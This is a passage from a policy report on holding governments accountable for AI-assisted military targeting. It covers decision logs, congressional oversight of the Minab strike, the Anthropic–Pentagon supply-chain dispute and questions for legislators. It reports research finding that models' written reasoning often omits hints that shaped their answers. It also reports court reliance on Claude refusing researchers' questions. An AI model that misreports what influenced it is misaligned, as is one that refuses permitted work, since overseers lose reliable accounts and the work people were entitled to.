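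Sanctions work badly if they punish honest mistakes as severely as false statements, because people then hide their mistakes. Separately, more people will approve requests if only rejections require a written explanation. Under the counter-drone order, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. ExecutiveGov mentions no matching rule for approvals. A ministry should ask for reasons of similar length for approvals and rejections.

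### The decision record

The chart is of little use unless investigators can find out what each person saw and did. The Pentagon already requires some of this information from teams that write software with AI. Under a rule in force since 8 September 2026, they must record the models, versions and important datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also treat the AI's code as unverified and remain fully accountable for it. A record of a strike or a major assessment has to contain more, because investigators need to reconstruct how people reached a judgment as well as how they made a product.

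| What to keep | In the warehouse case | What it can show later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | One image, 26 months old; one undated agent report | Whether anyone had recent evidence |
| Model version and settings | Detector version 4.2, threshold 80 per cent | Whether the staff used the approved system |
| Prompts and standing instructions | "List arms depots within 50 km of the front" | Whether the question assumed the answer |
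| Outputs, complete | Warehouse ranked seventh of 40 | What the software produced before anyone changed it |
| Edits | Analyst deleted "possibly disused" | Who removed a caveat |
| Rejected options | Wait a day for a new image | Whether the staff had considered a safer choice |
| Warnings | "Image exceeds age limit", on the colonel's screen at 09:14 | Whether the warning reached the person who decided |
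| Overrides and reasons | Colonel, 09:16: "Depot may be emptied tonight" | Whether the reason was sound on the evidence at the time |

Software should capture all of this automatically except the reasons, which the person who decides can give in a sentence or two. It should store the screen as the colonel saw it, including any warnings. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If an outside body holds a copy of the latest code, tampering with an earlier entry can be detected because the recalculated codes will no longer match that copy.

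Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each record is 50 megabytes, including images, 1,000 recommendations a day produce 50 gigabytes, or about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Some events, such as a general telephoning to ask why the list is taking so long, will still be missing from the log unless somebody writes them down.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the armed forces to preserve this text. It is worth preserving, but it may not show what caused the answer. The model generates both the reasoning and the answer one piece of text at a time, through a huge calculation that the text does not describe. The written steps can affect the answer because later text builds on them, but other influences that don't appear in the text can affect it too.

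A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and defended it with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged this in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced all of these, so a ministry should repeat the test on the model it uses.

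An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker evidence. If the investigator asks why the warehouse came seventh, the model will read the file and write a plausible answer, but it has no access to the calculation that produced the ranking.

Changing the inputs and running the system again is a more reliable way to find what caused a ranking than reading the system's written reasoning. Investigators could run the archived system 50 times on the original file and 50 times on a copy without the old "arms depot" label. If the warehouse makes the top ten in 45 of the first runs and only 6 of the second, the label caused most of the ranking, whatever the written reasoning contains. This works only with the same model version, so the contract must require the supplier to keep old versions available. The written reasoning can still suggest which inputs to remove first. If it contains an obvious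 mistake that a reviewer could have read at the time, it is also good evidence of a failure in the review.

### Secrecy, retention and candid advice

A complete record of a strike reveals what a country can intercept and photograph, so most of it will be secret. Investigators cannot ask for a file they do not know about, so the ministry can keep an index, at a low level of secrecy, that lists the date of each decision and the office that holds the record. It can also clear a few independent investigators to read everything, and its contracts should give them access to the supplier's technical documents.

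AI is also starting to affect who may read such files. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will use AI to help classify and declassify material, after a memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Faster declassification would help investigators, but if software classifies a file too highly, they could be denied access for years. When a strike is disputed, a person who had no part in the decision should therefore set the file's classification level.

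The American minimum of one year for keeping fast-changing sources is far too short for decisions about war. The Chilcot inquiry reported 13 years after the Iraq war began. A ministry might delete routine searches after a year but keep records of strikes and major assessments for 30 years. After an incident, it should protect every related file from changes or deletion on the same day, before anyone knows who was at fault. Keeping files for a long time is also risky, because they contain personal details of innocent people and would reveal a great deal to a spy who copied them. Staff can remove personal details that were irrelevant to the decision once the period for complaints and investigations has ended.

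Complete records may also make advice less candid. An analyst who expects investigators to read every draft may avoid asking the model an awkward question, or may settle the matter by telephone. There is little evidence on how common this would be. A sensible compromise would let any authorised reviewer see signed judgments, dissents and overrides, but seal exploratory prompts and abandoned drafts. Only an independent investigator could unseal these, after a serious incident, and managers could never use them in appraisals. Managers would learn less from everyday mistakes, though they could still study samples with the names removed.

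If records are making people cautious, dissents will become rarer, written reasons will grow shorter and more alike, and logged activity will drop just before difficult decisions. Junior staff have the most to lose if that happens, because when a strike goes wrong, the log may be an analyst's only proof that the screen showed no warning, or that the analyst objected and someone more senior went ahead.

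## Making governments answer for AI-assisted decisions

A complete record of the warehouse strike would show who saw the old image and who overrode the warning. But it would be secret, so voters depend on the few people who can demand the file, or at least an explanation, and tell the public some of what they find.

| Who asks | What they can demand | When | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
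| Minister | Any file, test result or briefing in the department | Before and after a decision | The office that bought the system often writes the answer |
| Legislature | Testimony, documents and conditions on money | Mostly afterwards, unless the law requires notice or a vote | The majority controls the power to compel; few members have technical staff with security clearance |
| Inspector general | Records and interviews inside the department | Usually afterwards, over a year or more | Can recommend but not order; the supplier may hold the model |
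| Court | Sworn evidence, and a binding order | After somebody with the right to sue brings a case | Judges avoid military decisions; secrecy rules keep evidence out |
| Public inquiry | Papers and witnesses from across government | Often years afterwards | The government sets the terms; the supplier may have retired the model |

Ministers see the most information and see it early, but they will have to defend whatever they find. Opposition legislators have more reason to investigate, but they usually lack the votes to force anyone to answer questions. An inspector general, the independent watchdog inside an American department, has good access, but the US defence secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds and must then tell Congress.

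Courts have the strongest powers but rarely use them in this field. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the government had linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their case because deciding it would have meant judging whether a military attack was justified. If a family sued over a bombing that an AI program had recommended, their case would probably be dismissed for the same reason before anyone examined the program.

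A lawsuit about another matter can still reveal how a government used AI. In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer swore in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI that a government version of its chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Members of Congress had been asking since March about AI's role in the war that included those strikes.

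### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why AI makes this kind of oversight harder. Secrecy is one black box, because it hides national security decisions from the public and from most legislators and judges. The AI model is a second black box inside the first, because even its users often can't follow how it turns data into an answer.

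Democracies have long handled secrecy by letting a few insiders oversee secret work on the public's behalf. Agency lawyers, inspectors general and legislators with access to secrets can ask whether officials acted lawfully and competently, and why they acted as they did. Deeks worries that AI weakens even these insiders' oversight. Suppose a legislator on the intelligence committee asks why the intelligence service thinks the army on the border will attack. An analyst could once take her through the dozen reports that mattered. If the estimate comes from a model that processed 40,000 messages, even a willing analyst may be unable to give her the reasons for it.

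Deeks has proposed a law for the riskiest uses of AI in national security, based on the American rules for covert action, which require the president to approve each operation and notify the congressional intelligence committees. She also sees a role for technology companies and allied governments, which are outside the usual system of oversight but can refuse to cooperate or ask awkward questions. In a policy brief for the Australian project described below, she recommends contracts that require suppliers to tell the defence department about a system's training data and limits. She also recommends open reviews after AI errors, modelled on those for civilian casualties.

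Two of the Senate bills that Just Security compares partly resemble her notification idea. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of certain high-consequence AI capabilities, though the Pentagon could delay the notice if disclosure might endanger national security. A bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt some autonomous weapons from review if Congress receives notice and does not object.

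Notification has well-known weaknesses. The few members who receive a secret notice often cannot discuss it with their staff or voters, and they may lack the knowledge to judge it alone. Deciding what counts as a new use is also hard. If every model update required a notice, members would probably stop reading them. If only new programmes required one, Congress might have heard about Maven in 2017, when it sorted drone footage, but not when a language model later began ranking targets. Officials will also object that notice takes time and risks leaks. That objection is fair in a crisis but weak for a system that takes months to buy.

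Secrecy seems to have hidden more of what went wrong at Minab than the model's opacity did. On the public accounts, a dated image, an analyst's note and a list of bypassed warnings would explain most of the failure, and a cleared investigator could understand all three without knowing how any model works. Investigators can also rerun an archived model with one input removed, which they cannot do with a general's decision. Deeks's argument is strongest when the judgment itself comes from the model, such as a forecast of what an enemy leader will do.

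### The dispute over the Minab findings

Members of Congress began asking about the school within two weeks of the strike. On 11 March 2026, more than 40 senators asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether his forces had used AI in targeting and had drawn up a no-strike list, and requested answers within a week, according to Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026). The next day, House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether "a human" had verified it. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) counts more than 120 signatures on that letter, while Truthout counts more than 150. Truthout reports that none of these letters had received a substantive reply by July.

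Hegseth did give the Senate Armed Services Committee a general assurance, saying, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). That may be true of every strike in the war, including the one on the school. The House members' question has a similar weakness, because the Pentagon could truthfully reply that people had verified the target several times. A better question would be what evidence the last person to verify the target had looked at, and how old that evidence was.

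Senator Kaine came closer in a letter on 24 July. He asked how analysts can report doubts about a target, what happens to the target afterwards, and why the school stayed on the list. His other four questions were about the unpublished report, including who still had to sign it. He did not mention AI, which makes sense if the main failure was in the database. He set a deadline of 14 August, but nobody has to answer a letter from one senator.

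The Pentagon has usually replied that the investigation is still going on. In October officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, according to The Straits Times. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would give the Pentagon 30 days after the report's completion to send it to the committee. The Pentagon could avoid that deadline indefinitely by not declaring the report complete. A fixed calendar date, with an interim report if work continues, would be harder to avoid. The clause would also send the report only to the committee, so the public might still not see it.

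Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and take over the committees on 3 January 2027, with Adam Smith and Jack Reed in line to chair the two armed services committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Chairs can call hearings and, with their committee's backing, issue subpoenas to compel answers. If the Pentagon defies a subpoena, a court case could take years, so control over funding may be more effective. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon and that the defence act faces an uncertain future.

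Congress may get the findings only because one party lost an election, which is a poor sign for the system. By then, ten months would have passed since the strike, during which commanders went on choosing targets.

### An inspector's report and a hearing

Investigators can trace AI's part in civilian deaths only if somebody records the deaths. The Pentagon adopted a plan for this in 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives by the September 2025 deadline.

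By February 2025, the department had mostly met seven objectives and partly met the other four. Then two senior officials proposed major changes. Hegseth announced no decision, but parts of the department stopped funding a database of civilian harm, lost or reassigned staff and ended the steering committee's meetings. The inspector general warned that the department might not be following a policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief did not accept that the department needed a plan to comply, and the recommendations remain unresolved.

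The Intercept (2026) reported that on the day the findings came out, the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The lost database could have helped to corroborate them.

The review also shows how slow and vulnerable an inspector can be. The office began it at the end of 2024, and the programme it was examining collapsed during the review. The Pentagon's inspector general was dismissed in the same period, and Just Security reports doubts about the successor's independence. A former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called the report a "whitewash" that understated the damage. Legislators could still use the report. *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, in Army Times, describes a House hearing at which Adam Smith told an Army leader that the department was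 breaking the law on civilian harm.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from campaign groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so members heard informed criticism from people who could not say what had happened in Iran. A week later, Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, reported another letter from Democratic lawmakers, this time about possible errors in AI-assisted operations.

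New legislation could make such questions easier to answer. The House draft of the defence act would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* calls this a "big change". But Just Security finds that most of the Senate bills would require technical failures to be recorded, while few would require reports on civilian harm or overreliance on the software. Palantir maintains that its software worked in Minab, so a record of technical failures might not cover what happened there.

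### The decision to go to war

An investigator can compare a strike with existing rules, but going to war is a political choice that nobody can undo, so the most valuable check comes before it. Germany's parliament normally has to approve an armed deployment in advance. British ministers can act without a vote, as they did in bombing Syria in 2018. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force first and reported it within the 48 hours that a 1973 law allows. In all three countries, legislators rely on assessments that others wrote, perhaps with AI.

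A project at the Australian National University studied the decision to resort to force from 2022 to 2025, with funding from Australia's defence department. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* sorts the project's concerns into four groups. First, AI may displace human judgment and upset deterrence. Second, leaders may accept its output without question and let their own expertise fade. Third, advice that nobody can explain may make a war look illegitimate at home and abroad. Fourth, the systems may change how organisations and chains of command work.

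Two contributors, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, think AI could help leaders see that a rival is acting out of fear, and they consider how it might have done so in the Cuban missile crisis. They also warn that leaders who rely on data may neglect the personal contact that builds trust. Benjamin Zala is more cautious about using AI where nuclear weapons are involved. He would limit what governments do with AI-assisted warnings and extend risk assessments to early-warning intelligence, including that of allies without nuclear weapons.

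AI could also change how ministers argue. Foreign, defence and finance ministers traditionally bring different information from their own departments. If all three read summaries from one system, they may agree sooner because they no longer have separate information with which to challenge each other. Ministers can also see a forecast of "80 per cent" and end a discussion that an ambassador's doubts should have prolonged. Other work from the project describes this as an AI version of groupthink and recommends that institutions routinely assign people to challenge the AI's advice. A cabinet could also have departments brief ministers separately and record each minister's reasons in the minister's own words.

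Influence may shift towards whoever runs the system. The official who words the query, sets the warning threshold or decides which sources to connect can shape the options without attending the meeting. If a minister asks for another forecast during the meeting, the person who produces it becomes an adviser. The integrators who set up the system have similar influence. A cabinet secretary should know who these people are and record what they changed, as with any other adviser.

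Deeks's brief for the project considers how a state might mistakenly use force because its AI system was badly trained, an enemy had poisoned the data, or two countries' systems had reacted to each other. She expects that this would usually break international law unless the mistake was honest and reasonable. She adds that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so governments should hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people.

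Leaders can also delegate decisions in advance. In the UVA Law interview *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Deeks recalls that President Eisenhower delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons to seven military officials. More recent presidents have let the armed forces launch cyber operations without asking first. Such delegations are often secret, and she asks whether Congress can at least require presidents to report them. A standing order that lets software respond to an attack raises the same question, and a legislature should see the order before the software acts.

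The project offers arguments and thought experiments but no observational study of a cabinet using AI, and nobody seems to have published one. But the precautions it recommends require little effort, and a government could try several of them in an exercise.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If legislators set few limits on military AI, the supplier's contract may contain the only specific ones. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then sought assurances that the department would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws in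 March 2026.

One argument for supplier safeguards is that companies know their own models. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable to control a weapon has good reason not to sell it for that purpose, and the government can buy from somebody else. "All lawful purposes" is also a loose limit, because the law does not explicitly restrict where AI can be used in the targeting process, Lyngaas reports. Government lawyers often interpret the remaining rules in secret. Voters can at least learn about the issue from a public argument over a contract.

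The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and the company may change its terms when its owners or commercial interests change. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a veto over defence policy that nobody gave it. Commanders also worry that software that refuses a task mid-operation could get people killed.

Courts have split over the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California struck down one and found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority attributed that designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and found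 no connection with the company's public advocacy.

Much of the difference lies in the statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and found it reasonable to fear a refusal during operations. The dissenting judge thought the Washington law also required malice.

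In mid-November Anthropic was challenging the Washington ruling, and the Pentagon could still exclude its products from defence contracts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government may now be able to use this power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. That could discourage companies from proposing any limits, including useful ones based on test results.

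Neither court decided who ought to set limits on military AI. The legislature has the strongest claim to set them, because it is elected, can debate in public and can bind both sides. The Senate's draft defence act would prohibit certain domestic surveillance with AI and the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. If passed, it would cover much of what Anthropic had sought by contract. But neither those prohibitions nor Anthropic's two limits would stop a person from approving a target that software had recommended based on old evidence.

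### Depending on one supplier

The dispute also showed how long it takes to replace a model. The Pentagon made its determination on 3 March and gave itself almost seven months, until 30 September, to end all its work with Anthropic. Most of the Iran campaign took place during that period. A ministry that depends on one supplier may have to accept its terms, price rises and faults for at least that long.

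The language models are probably easier to replace than Maven, since the Pentagon has agreements with several companies. Maven would be harder because Palantir's software connects the data feeds, maps and approval steps that its users work with. Such dependence weakens accountability as well as bargaining power. A minister who cannot do without a system has little reason to look for its faults, and a legislator who asks about them may be told that the answer is a trade secret.

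A ministry can reduce the risk by keeping its data and decision records in a format that another company's software can read. It can also keep a second model tested for the most important tasks and use it for a week every few months, so that staff learn what errors it makes. This costs money, and switching can cause mistakes. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing and to disclose any task the model is likely to refuse. Buying from two companies helps less if both models run on the same platform, because a platform fault would affect both.

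### What governments have promised one another

International commitments on decision support are broad and voluntary. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers military AI in general, including decision support. States that endorse it promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, auditable methods, testing, and training that reduces automation bias. The declaration provides for no inspections or penalties, but a legislator can still cite it when asking a government that endorsed it to show which official oversees each high-consequence system.

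States held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 under a UN General Assembly resolution, but created no binding rules on decision support. Human Rights Watch complained beforehand that existing declarations, including one from the Paris AI Action Summit on human control of AI-enabled weapons, use abstract language about "responsibility" that can obscure duties states already have under the law of war. It asked states to disclose immediately how their armed forces use AI in decisions about using force.

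### Questions for a legislator

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions that members can ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. The questions below also cover assessments and decisions to go to war. Legislators should ask the first seven when a ministry requests money for a system, because nobody will have time in a crisis. They should ask them again before any vote on the use of force. A government can publish many of the answers, such as error rates, review times and the age of its data, without revealing a source or a target. It should give the rest in a closed session with technical staff present.

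| When | Question | Answer that settles little | What to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Which judgments would change if the software were wrong? | "AI only supports our analysts" | A list of those judgments and who checked each |
| Before | How often is it wrong on this task? | "It is accredited" | Results, sample size and the tester's name |
| Before | What did analysts think before they saw its answer? | "They agreed with it" | Both answers, with any dissent |
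| Before | Could an automatic response start a war? | "Ministers are always in control" | Every standing order that lets software act |
| Before | How many targets a day can reviewers check properly? | "A human approves every strike" | Staff numbers, minutes per check and the daily cap |
| Before | How old is the evidence on fixed targets? | "We review the list regularly" | The share of records past their age limit |
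| Before | What if the supplier withdraws or the model refuses? | "We have several suppliers" | The date and result of the last exercise without it |
| After | What did the last person to verify the target look at? | "Staff validated it" | The evidence, its date and the time spent |
| After | Did anyone doubt the target or assessment? | "No warning reached the commander" | Every warning, and where it stopped |
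| After | Did the software contribute to the error? | "The system worked as designed" | A rerun of the archived version without the faulty input |
| After | How many civilians died? | "We cannot corroborate the reports" | The military's count beside an independent one |
| After | Do other targets have the same fault? | "We have learned lessons" | The number rechecked and the number removed |
| After | Who answers for each failure? | "Responsibility lies with the chain of command" | Names or posts, duties and any sanction |
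| After | When will the findings come out? | "The investigation is ongoing" | A fixed date, and the name of anyone who can delay it |
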